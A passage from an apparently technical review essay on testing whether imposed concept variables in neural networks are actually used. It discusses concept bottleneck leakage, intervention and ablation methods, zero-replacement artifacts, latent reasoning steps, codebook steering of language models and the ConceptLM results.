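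The loss is also zero when the residual holds both location and wing colour, so the proof establishes sufficiency but not localisation. To argue for localisation, Espinosa Zarlenga relies on the hypothesis that neural networks tend to learn simpler solutions first. A network that uses the wing colour already stored in a known place only needs to learn where the bird is, while one that ignores that place must also work out the wing colour again and store it elsewhere. Experiments support this argument, but it has not been proved.

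Training probably also encourages the classifier more directly to use the supplied value, because doing so reduces mistakes. The supplied value is always right, while the network's own estimate of the wing colour is sometimes wrong. This effect disappears if the network has memorised its training images. On SUN, a scene dataset with 717 categories and only about 20 images in each, Espinosa Zarlenga switched off 75% of the residual units at random during training to discourage memorising and make the classifier rely more on the concepts.

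### Five hundred unlabelled units

The main experiment uses the bird photographs but keeps only 7 of the 28 concept groups, which leaves 22 concepts for 200 species. The leaky model is a hybrid whose 22 concept scores and 500 unlabelled units all feed the same linear final layer. Espinosa Zarlenga treats an independent bottleneck, which has only the 22 scores, as the leak-free baseline.

With L_int, the hybrid identified 73.31% of the birds correctly and the leak-free model 47.61%. Their concept scores were almost equally good. The concept ROC-AUC, which is how often a score ranks a photograph with the concept above one without it, was 93.65% for the hybrid and 93.90% for the leak-free model. The hybrid improved when given true concept values. After several corrections it was more accurate than the leak-free model was with all 22 concepts correct, so the corrections had not destroyed the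 extra information.

With an incomplete concept list, the response to corrections depended on the loss. Without it, several leaky designs, including the hybrid, barely responded to corrections on the 22-concept list, though the same designs did respond when trained on the complete list of 112. A network with an incomplete list has to carry some information outside its concepts, and nothing in ordinary training makes it keep using the concepts as well.

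Results were similar on four other datasets for designs in which the leaked information survives a correction. When each concept is a single number, correcting the concept still overwrites the leaked information. On a set of animal photographs, with only 9 of 85 concepts, a model of this kind trained with L_int started out more accurate than the leak-free model but lost accuracy as concepts were corrected. The toy network with the graded score failed in the same way.

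Espinosa Zarlenga also tested whether the hybrid uses the concepts as the leak-free model does, by counting how many of the five inputs with the largest final-layer weights for each species the two models share. They shared 4.31 on average. Two leak-free models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45, which is not significantly more. A hybrid trained without L_int shared only 2.01 with the leak-free model. Five inputs picked at random from the hybrid's 522 would include about 0.05 of the leak-free model's top five on average, so even the hybrid trained without L_int gave large weights to some of the same concepts.

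This is good evidence that the hybrid attaches the right concepts to the right species, but weaker evidence that those concepts account for its answers, since many small weights can outweigh a few large ones. If all the inputs were equally active, 500 weights of 0.05 would contribute 25 in total and five weights of 1 would contribute 5. The accuracy figures suggest that the unlabelled units matter a great deal. The hybrid must be right on at least a quarter of the test photographs where the leak-free model is wrong, and its concept scores are no better than that model's. A user who reads the top five concepts for one of those photographs may see a sensible explanation that wouldn't have been enough to produce the answer.

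Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the concept list is incomplete, the leak-free model can't fully explain the species either, and that a partial explanation is better from an accurate model than from an inaccurate one. But the leak-free model's concept scores at least determine its prediction, even when that prediction is wrong.

### Corrections on unfamiliar images

The residual can also undermine corrections when noise distorts it, a problem Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call leakage poisoning. They tested models on noisy photographs, in which up to 10% of the colour values had been set to their minimum or maximum. Once every concept was correct, an ordinary bottleneck with one number per concept was as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones, because the corrections had replaced everything that came from the image. Concept embedding models, which give each concept a vector computed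 from the image, were still much less accurate on the noisy photographs. The noise had also distorted their residual information, which nobody can correct because it has no label.

Their own design, MixCEM, gives each concept two fixed vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", which are the same for every image. It then adds an image-specific residual, multiplied by 1 − H(p), where p is the predicted probability of the concept and H is its uncertainty in bits. The network keeps about 71% of the residual when p is 0.95, but only about 3% when p is 0.6. This works because noisy images usually make the concept predictions less certain. On the animal photographs with few concepts, MixCEM's accuracy on noisy images after corrections was up to about 48% better than the concept embedding model's.

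Even so, corrections didn't always restore MixCEM's accuracy to its level on clean images. On the incomplete bird task, MixCEM and the concept embedding model both normally reach about 74%. Corrupting 5% of the colour values reduced them to 29.7% and 24.1% before any correction. The hybrid's 73.31% was measured on photographs like those it was trained on. The 500 unlabelled units could make corrections much less effective on other kinds of images, and Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this as a legitimate concern but doesn't try to rule it out.

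### A network with no concept loss

Espinosa Zarlenga's defence of leakage includes an experiment with no concept loss. Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary network, picked 22 units in its second-to-last layer and assigned one concept to each. Training used only the task loss and L_int, neither of which compares a unit's own value with its label. The network still became more accurate when given true concept values at test time, and the units' own values had a mean concept ROC-AUC of 80.79%, where 50% is chance level. A year earlier, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had similarly found that MixCEM still responded well to corrections with the weight on its concept loss set to zero.

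The training still uses concept labels, even without a concept loss. L_int overwrites the 22 units with true labels for every training photograph, much as Ye and Cui fed correct topic flags into Phi-3-Mini before it had to produce them. The result shows that a network can come to represent a concept because the concept was useful as an input.

On one reading, training made the units represent the concepts. This probably happened because the final layer uses the same weights whether a unit holds the concept's true value or its own. When the "black wings" unit holds the true value, training gives it positive weights for black-winged species. When it holds its own value, those weights make a high value help identify the same species. The task loss therefore pushes the value up for black-winged species and down for others, which brings it closer to the label.

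The agreement may depend more on the species than on the wings, though. As with ordinary concept training on this dataset, a unit that recognises black-winged species by their heads would also score well on "black wings".

On the other reading, training taught the network to respond to a control it doesn't otherwise use. Suppose a network has its own estimate of the wings, a, which is 1 for black and −1 for pale, and of the location, b, which is 1 for water and −1 for land. It also has a slot, s, labelled "black wings", and it answers yes if

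4·(s − 0.5) + a + 2b > 2.

When the network runs by itself, s is 0.5 for every photograph.

| The network's estimates | By itself, s = 0.5 | User sets s = 1 | User sets s = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| black wings, water | 3: yes | 5: yes | 1: no |
| pale wings, water | 1: no | 3: yes | −1: no |
| black wings, land | −1: no | 1: no | −3: no |
| pale wings, land | −3: no | −1: no | −5: no |

The network responds correctly to every correction. For example, if it has mistaken a black-winged bird on water for a pale one, setting s to 1 correctly changes its answer to yes. But s has no role in the network's unaided answers, because it never varies unless it is set by hand. Plotting accuracy against corrections could not reveal this.

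The trained network isn't that extreme, since a constant slot would have a ROC-AUC of 50%, not 80.79%. But 80.79% is well below the 93.65% that the hybrid reached with a concept loss, so the values that users supply differ more from the network's normal values than they do in the hybrid. The case for the first reading is much stronger in the hybrid. Its concept scores are accurate and vary from one photograph to the next, and its linear final layer gives them large weights, so its unaided output must depend on them. How much of the output they account for is still unknown.

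One way to separate the readings is to copy a unit's own value from one photograph to another instead of supplying the label. In the toy network this changes nothing, because it replaces 0.5 with 0.5. In a network that normally uses the unit, copying the value from a photograph of a black-winged bird to one of a pale bird should shift the prediction towards black-winged species.

### Unnamed codes that steer a language model

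Tamkin and colleagues ran roughly this kind of experiment in 2023 on networks with unnamed internal codes. They trained small transformers (the architecture behind most language models) on sequences from an artificial machine with 100 states, each of which could lead to ten others. The networks saw each state as two digits, such as 4 and 0 for state 40. They contained codebooks, each of which replaced the activations passing through it with a single learned code at each step.

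The researchers then looked for codes that were active in particular states. These codes indicated the right state with 97.1% precision, compared with 70.5% for the best individual neurons. The researchers then replaced the code for the current state with the code for another. When they did this in several layers, the network's next-digit predictions, averaged over 500 random transitions, were close to those for the substituted state. Replacing the code in only one layer had a much smaller effect, so the network kept copies of the state in several places.

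These swaps use codes that the network itself produces in other situations, so they are better evidence of normal use than a label entered by hand. However, adding codebooks to the network in this experiment reduced the share of valid transitions it generated from 96.8% to 63.7%. Networks that used more codes at a time lost less accuracy, but their states would have been harder to change by swapping one code at a time.

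Tamkin and colleagues also steered language models. They trained a model with 410 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, with each codebook passing on eight codes at a time. They looked for codes that stayed active through most of a passage, read the passages, and kept the codes that seemed to follow a topic. Then they switched those codes on at every word as the model generated text, either by replacing one of the eight codes in each relevant codebook or by filling all eight places with the topic code.

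| Topic | Texts on the topic, no steering | One code replaced | All eight replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| Films | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90.0% |
| Songs | 20.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% |

A simple word-based classifier checked whether a text mentioned the topic. The code was active from the beginning, but the model often introduced the topic many words later, at a point where it fitted, so the codes did more than insert a particular word.

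The codes were named after training, so the experiment tests those names, and the results supported them. The weaker intervention is more informative, because filling all eight places with one code removes everything else that codebook would have passed on. This shows what the code can do when it dominates, but less about its usual contribution. The model also had unrestricted layers between its codebooks, so the codes were never the only route to the output. The bottleneck reduced the model's accuracy at predicting the next token from 50.5% to 46.7%, which is about the accuracy of an ordinary model with 160 million parameters.

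This result shows that discrete variables inside a language model can influence what it writes in a way people can describe. But the variables here are codes that nobody defined beforehand, so a usable control doesn't depend on imposing names. Imposing an ontology also lets the designer choose which concepts will have a control.

### State fields in a prompt

Interventions are easier in agents that keep their state as text, since the experimenter only has to edit the prompt. In *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, Jia (2026) gave two commercial language models a choice of actions and varied which parts of the state they received. Both models chose the expected action every time, whether they received the full state or only the field that determined the action. In the highest-scoring control, they received information about how often each action was correct but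 nothing about the current case, and they chose the expected action 20.8% of the time. When Jia substituted the field from a different case, one model followed it 96% of the time and the other 53%.

But the decisive field contains the action code. A model can get a perfect score by copying this code into its answer, whatever the field is called, without using any concept of memory, reasons or constraints. The experiment therefore shows that the models read the field, but provides little evidence about whether the field's category matters. Jia states that "causal" refers to controlled changes to the prompt, not to any mechanism inside the model, and that the field carries the code by design.

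Another experiment in the paper avoids the problem. Six models had to find the file responsible for a reported software bug, and their state fields came from the bug report and the code repository, without the answer. A score for how well each model's choices followed its state improved predictions of which files it would find, raising the ROC-AUC from 0.873 to 0.935. Following the state is evidently associated with finding the right file, but testing whether dividing the state into named fields helped would require a comparison with the same information in plain, unlabelled text.

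## Removing a state variable or closing the other routes

An intervention that sets a variable's value shows whether the output follows that value, but the network may still have another source for the same information. Removing the variable shows whether the network can produce the same output without it.

The toy network answers yes when 3c + 2·h2 − 4 is above zero. To remove c, a researcher replaces it with one fixed value for all four photographs. Whichever value they choose, the network gets at least one photograph wrong, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 75% at best. The finished network therefore needs c, but the task doesn't, because a network trained again without c can learn the rule h1 − 1.5 > 0 and get all four photographs right.

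The opposite error is also possible. Suppose a network stores the wing colour in two places and can use either. Removing only one copy doesn't change the network's behaviour, so a researcher who removes them one at a time will wrongly conclude that both are unused. To find out what a variable contributes, the researcher also has to know what the other routes can do.

### Switching off a side channel

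In a concept model with a side channel, a researcher can leave the concepts in place and close the side channel instead. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) calls this "bottleneck mode". The final classifier still receives the concepts computed from the image, but its side-channel values come from the training set as a whole, and the model averages its predictions over them. The side channel therefore carries no information about that image. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of images for which the model gives the same answer in bottleneck mode as in ordinary use.

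A high score can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. The toy network that answers by h1 alone gives c no weight. If h1 comes from a randomly chosen photograph, the network outputs yes a quarter of the time, so bottleneck mode always outputs no. That matches the ordinary answer for three photographs out of four, so a network that never uses its concept scores 75%. For a score of 60% on 1,000 images, Debot and Marra give a 95% interval of 58% to 62%, but the inequality they cite gives roughly 56% to 64%.

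Debot and Marra tested five designs on two datasets. In CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the named attributes don't fully determine the answer. In MNIST-Addition, the network adds two handwritten digits, and the concepts (which digits they are) fully determine the sum. Models trained only for accuracy had low independence scores on both. Even on the addition task, designs with a flexible final classifier used a side channel they didn't need. When trained with an added penalty for disagreement between the two modes, these designs reached high accuracy from the concepts alone.

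Designs with a linear final layer couldn't do this. A weighted sum of the concepts can't always express the answer, as in the task of flagging birds whose wing colour is usual for the place. In such cases the side channel supplies combinations of the concepts, not facts missing from the list, so it would still be needed if the list were more complete.

Heavy use of a side channel doesn't mean the model needs it. Debot and Marra trained a linear design to judge whether a CelebA face was young. Without the penalty, it was 84.94% accurate, and many of its largest weights were on unnamed side-channel units. Adding the penalty moved the weight to concepts such as grey hair, and accuracy was still 84.75%.

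Another way to discourage reliance on the side channel is to switch parts of it off at random during training. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that switching parts off more often made the concepts more important to the prediction, and that doing so mattered most when many concepts were missing. In Debot and Marra's comparison, this method increased independence from the side channel only until accuracy began to fall.

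Debot and Marra also point out that a model can respond well to corrections even when its side channel carries a lot of information about the answer. Bottleneck mode would therefore be a useful test of the residual in Steerling-8B and of Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid, whose 500 unlabelled units might account for much of its accuracy.

### A prediction head with two places to look

Closing a route during training can change what a state variable contains. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, trained a world model patterned on DreamerV3. Its state consists of h, a continuous memory carried from step to step, and z, a discrete latent with unnamed codes.

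Vakalis used an artificial environment where the variables that the state should contain were known. These were a few slowly changing numbers that controlled part of a small image. The image also contained an irrelevant pattern that varied much more. A linear probe could recover the numbers from the image with an R² of about 0.85, so the information was available. The network had to redraw the image from h and z, and a prediction head had to answer queries about the numbers.

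When the head could read both h and z, it got the needed numbers from h, and z held the irrelevant pattern instead. When the head could read only z, the needed numbers appeared there. As Vakalis gave the queries more weight in training, the R² for recovering the needed numbers from z rose from 0.547 to 0.877. This depended on training with the right answers to the queries. In a version with two needed numbers, shuffling the answers between training examples reduced the R² to −0.04, slightly worse than always guessing the average, although a probe could still read the irrelevant pattern.

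A removal test on the first network would have shown that z was useless for the queries. That would be true of that network but not of the design. In the second network, the head receives only z, and z holds what the queries need, so the queries clearly depend on it.

### Reachability, admission and assignment

Vakalis separates three questions about any variable that a state ought to contain:

- Reachability: does any training signal contain enough information to identify the variable?
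- Admission: can a simple probe recover it from the trained state, above a threshold fixed in advance?
- Assignment: if several routes could supply it, which one does?

Here, a route means a source of information and the way training on that source shapes the state. An object's colour is visible in every frame, so training a network to redraw the image can put colour into its state. If an instruction is shown only once, the network has to remember it. Friction is never visible, but the network can infer it from how objects move.

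A network may fail to represent a variable that it could compute from its input. In another environment, the hidden variable was how strongly each value in a sequence depended on the previous one. Simple statistics of the input recovered it with an R² of 0.81, but Vakalis's probes found none of it in the trained states. Using the variable would have lowered the total prediction loss by only about 0.3%, so training did little to favour computing it. Adding a head to predict the variable brought the R² to 0.78 in one run. In the other run, the network memorised its training episodes until Vakalis gave the new head ten times as much weight.

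Admission also depends on how many independent things the network has to predict. Let L be the list of needed variables, Σ their covariance matrix, and Y = UᵀL the training target, where each column of U defines one weighted sum of the variables. The supervision rank is

r = rank(UᵀΣU),

the number of independent sums in the target. If L1 and L2 vary independently, a target made up of L1, L2 and L1 + L2 has rank two, because the third sum follows from the others.

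With four needed variables and a single number as the target, such as one reward, z recovered the four with an R² of only 0.10. With all four as targets, the R² was 0.765. This comparison also changed the form of the prediction head, so Vakalis ran another in which only the target varied. The number of variables in z matched the number of independent targets, from one to four. Giving a single target more weight didn't add a second variable. The counts were the same, on average over three runs, when the targets went through the head that predicts future reward.

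So a single overall reward is unlikely to put several separate concepts into a state. But the rule applies only to variables that the other training signals don't already put there. When all four variables were visible in every frame, reconstructing the image was enough to put them all in the state, and the reward head added nothing. The one-to-four result also comes from small synthetic environments with linear targets, and Vakalis doesn't claim it holds for every reward.

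### The route that should have won

To study assignment, Vakalis made one variable available through two routes. The network could read it from a single frame or infer it from how the system responded to known pushes over time. Each route could supply the variable when the network trained with that route alone.

Vakalis measured each route's "demand", which is how much the training loss rises when a simple predictor replaces the information from that route. A natural guess is that the network will use the route with higher demand. Vakalis picked one setting where the frame route had higher demand and one where the temporal route did, and recorded before training the prediction that the network would use the frame route in the first and the temporal route in the second.

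The prediction failed. The frame route carried the variable in every run in both settings. In the second setting, the temporal route's demand was clearly higher, and the result was about 51 standard errors from what the prediction required. Yet the temporal route could carry the variable in that setting. When Vakalis removed the frame route during training, the network learned to use the temporal route, and the probe recovered the variable with an R² of 0.8969.

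Vakalis doesn't know why the network ends up using the frame route. That route might be easier to learn, and once the network can get the variable that way, training puts less pressure on it to learn another. Whatever the cause, a designer can't infer which route a network uses from how valuable each route would be. An imposed variable could be the more valuable source of some fact and still go unused because the network learned to get that fact from another source first.

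Sometimes even the architecture, data and training schedule don't determine the outcome. Vakalis trained 20 networks under identical conditions, near the point where the temporal route was just becoming detectable, and nine crossed the probe's threshold. The threshold was low, an R² of 0.03, so even a weak signal could cross it, but no run landed in the range that Vakalis had marked out around it. After a quarter of the training, none of 20 runs had crossed the threshold.

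Vakalis identifies the carrier in a finished network by replacing one stream of information with the same stream from another episode and repeating the probe. The probe's score has to fall when the suspected route is removed, stay the same when the other route is removed or a placebo replacement is made, and drop to the no-information level when both routes are removed. If any check fails, Vakalis records a failure of the instrument and doesn't name a carrier. Removing both routes also covers the case of the duplicated wing colour, where removing either copy alone changes nothing.

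### Five states, one of them idle

A single network can contain both essential and idle state variables. In *AI Mental Models*, Anthony (2026) built a network with 635 trainable parameters to predict how people answer syllogisms, which are puzzles such as "all A are B, some B are C, what follows?" For each of 64 syllogisms, the network predicts the share of people who give each of nine possible responses. One pathway produces a quick guess. Another, the "deliberation" pathway, has five small states and a gate that sets how much each contributes to the answer. Anthony fixed the number of states in the design and worked out what each one did after training.

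Anthony then removed one state at a time from the trained network, scaled up the gate weights of the other four so they again summed to one, and tested it on 13 syllogisms it hadn't trained on. The last column shows the correlation between the network's predictions and people's responses.

| State removed | Test syllogisms where it had the largest gate weight | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.8475 |
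| 1 | 1 | 0.7331 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.7384 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.8474 |
| 4 | 11 | 0.2642 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.5519 |

This network needs state 4 and does not use state 3. State 1 has the strongest case for a label, because on its own it nearly always produces the response "some A are not C", and removing it raised the error on that response from 0.09 to 0.18.

The result for state 5 is harder to explain, because removing it lowered the correlation more than removing state 1 or state 2, although it never had the largest gate weight on the test syllogisms. Part of the reason is that the gate mixes the states, so a state can affect the output without ever having the largest weight. Rescaling the remaining weights may also have contributed to the drop by exaggerating the other states. Suppose the gate gives 0.5 to state 4, 0.4 to state 5 and 0.1 to state 1. Without state 5, the other two rise to 0.83 and 0.17, a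 mixture that the network may never have produced in training.

Anthony repeated the training with five other random starts and divisions of the data. Each run had one dominant state and at least one that never had the largest weight, but these weren't the same states in every run. The dominant state on the test syllogisms was state 2, 3, 1, 1 and 4 in turn. If a network were trained from scratch without state 4, another state would therefore probably take over its role, although Anthony didn't try this. In the third run, the state whose removal did the most damage had never had the largest weight on any syllogism, in training or testing. Reporting the correlations to four decimal places also overstates their precision, because there were only 13 test syllogisms.

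### Why zero is a bad stand-in for nothing

A removed variable still needs a value, because the rest of the network takes it as input. Setting it to zero can do damage that has nothing to do with lost information. Suppose a network outputs yes when h1 − 1.5 + (s − 5) is above zero, and s is always 5. Because s never changes, it carries no information about the photograph, but setting it to zero makes the network output no every time.

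Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two effects deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information the variable carried about the input. Spoofing happens when the replacement gives the network false information or puts it in a state that never occurred in training. To minimize spoofing, they search for the constant that changes the network's original outputs least on average. No other replacement that ignores the input can do better on average, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants and the best constant is at least as good as the mixture.

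They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences that it must complete with the right person's name. For the median component, replacing its output with the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 33.0% as much as using its average value, and 17.7% as much as using its value from another input. So for a typical component, nearly nine-tenths of the importance measured by zeroing came from the choice of zero as the replacement.

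*Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) shows how this can lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. Yang, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a language model, to do some of its reasoning without writing words. The model emits a marker, feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input for a few steps, then emits a closing marker and returns to ordinary text. These latent steps have no named content, but the designers set them aside for reasoning, so the same question applies to them.

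On competition mathematics problems, Yang and colleagues replaced the hidden state fed into each latent step with zeros or with a random vector of the same length, or skipped the latent steps. They relied mainly on the problems where the unaltered model had used latent steps and answered correctly.

| Treatment of the latent steps | Accuracy, selected subset | Accuracy, all problems tested |
|---|---|---|
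| Random vector, same length | 90.5% | 72% |
| Skipped | 81.0% | 70% |
| Zeros | 33.3% | 42% |

The random-vector result is evidence against their conclusion that the answer depends on the specific hidden state and that an arbitrary non-zero vector can't replace it. With thousands of components, a random vector is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to the original, so the replacement keeps the hidden state's length and almost nothing else. Yet the model still gave about nine in ten of its original correct answers. Zeroing the hidden state lost 66.7 points, and at least 57.2 of those can't come from losing its contents, because the random vector removes the contents too. A more likely explanation is that the model never received an all-zero input in training.

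The 9.5-point drop with the random vector could reflect a loss of useful content, but the choice of problems makes it hard to tell. Yang and colleagues selected problems the unaltered model had solved, so it scores 100% on the subset. A disturbance can therefore only lower the score, and any problems the disturbed model newly solves aren't counted. The subset may also contain as few as 21 problems, since all three losses are multiples of 1/21 to the published precision. In that case, the model failed 14 problems after zeroing, four after skipping and two with the random vector.

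The model does worse when its latent steps are skipped, and Yang and colleagues also infer from this that the steps aren't redundant. Skipping removes the extra steps of computation, which the random vector leaves in place. Those steps may help even when their contents are meaningless, although a difference of two problems wouldn't be much evidence of that. The experiment also left the model another route to the answer, since it could redo lost work in its visible text. When it used latent steps and answered correctly, it produced on average about seven of them and some 1,200 tokens of text.

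Other studies of latent reasoning disagree about whether the latent steps matter. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) found that removing the early latent vectors sharply reduced performance. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) found that the need for them depended on the task. In models that reason about pictures, *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) found almost no change after replacing latent tokens with noise or near-zero values, so near-zero values aren't always destructive.

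*What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) tried several uninformative replacements for the original values in four such models, and in each model at least one left accuracy about the same. One such result is enough to show that the model didn't need the original values for that accuracy. A drop in accuracy would be much weaker evidence that the values were needed, because the replacement itself, rather than the loss of the original values, may have caused it.

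### What a fair removal test needs

The replacement should be a value that normally occurs in the network. The simplest option is to copy the variable from another input, as Vakalis does with whole streams of information. For the latent steps, that would be the hidden state from a different problem. A copied value can still disrupt the network, because it may conflict with everything else the network has computed about the input. Li and Janson's best constant reduces this problem, but it may be a value that never occurs naturally. It makes sense to try both and to be wary of any result that appears with only one of them.

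Setting components to zero may also make a removal look more harmless than it is. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, found that a language model could still produce the same next word when all but eight components at that position were set to zero. In that model, the contributions against the predicted word add up to about twenty times the net contribution towards it. Zeroing the other components removes their opposition as well as their support, so the prediction may be easier to preserve than if those components were given values from other inputs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main removal experiments with average values because zero is an arbitrary value for the model.

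Researchers should also train the network again without the variable, because removal from a finished network can't show what it would have learned instead. The two tests have four possible outcomes:

| | Retrained network does as well | Retrained network does worse |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the variable from the finished network does harm | The network uses the variable, but has an alternative | The network uses the variable, and the design needs it |
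| Removing it does no harm | The variable is idle or duplicated | The variable helped the network learn, and the finished network can do without it |

The toy network with c and the frame route in Vakalis's competition belong in the top left, and Anthony's state 4 probably does too. Koh and colleagues' multitask network belongs in the bottom right, because its concept scores had no path to the answer but training on them reduced its errors.

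Finally, the test needs several training runs, and more than the usual three if the outcome is close. If each run has a 45% chance of using a route, as in Vakalis's 20 networks, three runs will all agree about a quarter of the time, and a researcher would then mistake chance for a fixed property of the design. Five runs will all agree about 7% of the time.

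## Training the same network with and without the ontology

To learn what a network would have learned without the imposed variable, which tests on the finished network can't show, researchers train one network with the imposed structure and another without it, keeping everything else the same. Comparing the two can detect benefits that intervening on the variable or removing it would miss, such as the lower error rate of Koh and colleagues' multitask network, whose concept scores had no path to the answer.

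Even if the network trained with the ontology does better than the one trained without it, its output may not depend on the named variables, or may depend on them for reasons unrelated to their names.

### What has to be equal

Suppose a designer adds a "black wings" score to a bird classifier, with two extra layers to compute it, and accuracy rises by two points. The score may deserve the credit, but several other things have changed:

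- The new network has more parameters, so the ordinary network should get two extra layers as well.
- The amount of computation may differ even when the parameter counts match, because some layers can process shorter inputs than others.
- The two networks may have learned from different data. This is a particular danger when researchers compare object slots with the features of a general-purpose vision model, which may have trained on millions of other images.
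- Somebody labelled the wings, so the new network had more supervision. The ordinary network should learn from the same labels in some way that doesn't impose the variable.

The multitask network has no bottleneck, so it serves as a control for supervision. Training on the labels gave it a 1.3-point gain over the standard network. Anyone who compared a bottleneck network only with the standard network would wrongly credit that gain to the bottleneck.

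A learning rate chosen for one design can also work badly for the other, in which case the comparison measures the effect of the learning rate rather than that of the ontology.

### Predicting concepts as well as words

Language models normally learn by predicting the next token. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*, add a second prediction task. Their model, ConceptLM, works as follows:

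1. It averages the hidden states of every four consecutive tokens into one vector.
2. It divides this vector into segments, each with its own codebook of 64 learned codes.
3. Two additional layers use the averaged vectors so far to predict the next one. For each segment they assign weights to the 64 codes, and the weighted sum is the predicted segment.
4. The model adds the predicted vector, called a concept, to the tokens' hidden states and predicts the next token from the total.

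Training minimises the sum of the usual next-token error, the squared distance between the predicted concept and the averaged vector that follows, and a codebook loss that keeps the codes close to the averaged vectors.

This is a weak form of imposition. The concepts have no names, and the hidden states reach the output directly as well as through the concepts. The predicted concept isn't discrete, because step 3 passes on a weighted blend of codes. For example, if two codes were 0 and 1, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, it would pass on 0.7. The number of possible code combinations also restricts the model very little. Twelve segments allow 64¹², or about 4.7 × 10²¹, combinations, compared with 6.25 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token sequences from a vocabulary of 50,000.

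Liu and colleagues trained versions of two older language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, from scratch. The table gives average accuracy on nine tasks, such as completing passages and answering science questions. The "extra layers" model is an ordinary model with two layers added to match ConceptLM's parameter count. ContextLM is an earlier design that also works on groups of tokens, but it has no codebook or separate loss for predicting the next concept.

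| Model | Ordinary | Extra layers | ContextLM | ConceptLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M parameters | 38.0 | 38.4 | 39.1 | 38.9 |
| GPT-2, 355M | 40.6 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 42.3 |
| GPT-2, 774M | 42.8 | 42.8 | 43.9 | 44.0 |
| GPT-2, 1.5B | 43.9 | 43.5 | 45.0 | 45.1 |
| Pythia, 70M | 34.6 | – | 38.2 | 38.2 |
| Pythia, 160M | 40.3 | – | 42.0 | 42.9 |
| Pythia, 410M | 47.5 | – | 48.2 | 48.3 |

(The paper labels the 39.1 in the first row as a ConceptLM result, but its position suggests that it belongs to ContextLM.)

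ConceptLM beat the ordinary model at every size. Its lead over the GPT-2 models with extra layers grew from 0.5 points at the smallest size to 1.6 at the largest, so additional parameters can't explain the gain. But averaged over the seven rows, ConceptLM was 1.7 points better than the ordinary model, and ContextLM was 1.5 points better. Most of the benefit therefore came from processing text in groups of four tokens, and the codebook and concept loss together added about 0.2 points.

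Another experiment kept ConceptLM's architecture fixed and removed training losses. It used the 160M Pythia model and a tenth of the training text. I recomputed the accuracies from the individual task scores because some of the printed averages don't match them. Perplexity measures error in predicting text, so lower is better.

| Training | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptLM, next-token loss only | 39.4 | 69.3 |
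| With codebook loss | 39.4 | 75.6 |
| With concept loss | 39.5 | 76.3 |
| With both | 40.3 | 68.1 |
| Ordinary model, two extra layers | 40.2 | 71.4 |

Adding both losses raised accuracy by 0.9 points, which is evidence that predicting concepts changed what the network learned. About a quarter of that gain came from WinoGrande, where the score rose from 50.7% to 53.0% and guessing gives 50%. An ordinary model with two extra layers did almost as well as the complete ConceptLM. With six extra layers in each model, ConceptLM's lead was larger, at 0.7 points. Accuracy stayed between 40.0% and 40.4% as the codebook grew from 8 to 256 codes per segment, which is hard to explain if a well-chosen concept vocabulary produced the gain.

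Liu and colleagues also continued the training of Llama 3.1 8B, a finished language model, on 9.6 billion tokens in three versions.

| Test | Plain continued training | Two extra ordinary layers | ConceptLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 64.3 | 64.5 | 64.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 34.8 | 35.0 | 35.1 |
| AGIEval | 54.2 | 53.3 | 54.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 36.7 | 36.1 | 36.5 |
| Average | 47.5 | 47.2 | 47.6 |

The paper emphasises the 0.4-point lead over the parameter-matched model. Much of that lead exists because adding two ordinary layers made the parameter-matched model worse than plain continued training. The lead over plain continued training is 0.1 points, which another run could easily reverse. New layers are hard to fit into a finished model, as Liu and colleagues point out, so the experiment may underestimate what concept prediction could do in an 8B model trained from scratch.

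The evidence that ConceptLM reduces training time is stronger. Its concept layers process a quarter as many positions, so training the 8B model took 71 hours, compared with 80 for the parameter-matched model. The saving comes from averaging tokens into groups, and a design without codes would save as much.

### Discrete, sparse or just easier for a small network

Researchers have made a stronger case for discrete latents in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) introduced DreamerV2, an earlier version of the world model that Vakalis adapted. The paper compared a categorical form of the sampled variable z, which takes one of a finite set of codes, with a Gaussian form, which takes a continuous value drawn from a bell curve. The categorical form did better on 42 video games, worse on 8 and about the same on 5.

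One explanation the paper suggests is that categorical variables can better predict distinct outcomes. If a ball may bounce left or right, a categorical variable can give half the probability to each outcome, but a bell curve has one peak, so it must either favour one side or spread over everything in between. Categorical variables may also be easier to train because of how their gradients are estimated. The comparison doesn't test either explanation, and it changes several properties of z at once.

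Meyer, White and Machado (2023), in *Harnessing Discrete Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, tried to separate those properties. They used small grid worlds in which an agent has to reach a goal, in some cases by passing through a gap in a wall or by picking up a key to open a door. First they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image and then reconstructs it. They froze it and trained a second network, the world model, to predict how the compressed representation changes after each action. The representation took one of three forms:

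- dense and continuous, with most numbers active
- sparse and continuous, with most numbers at or near zero and the rest free to vary
- discrete, as a series of one-hot vectors, each of which has a single 1 and is otherwise 0

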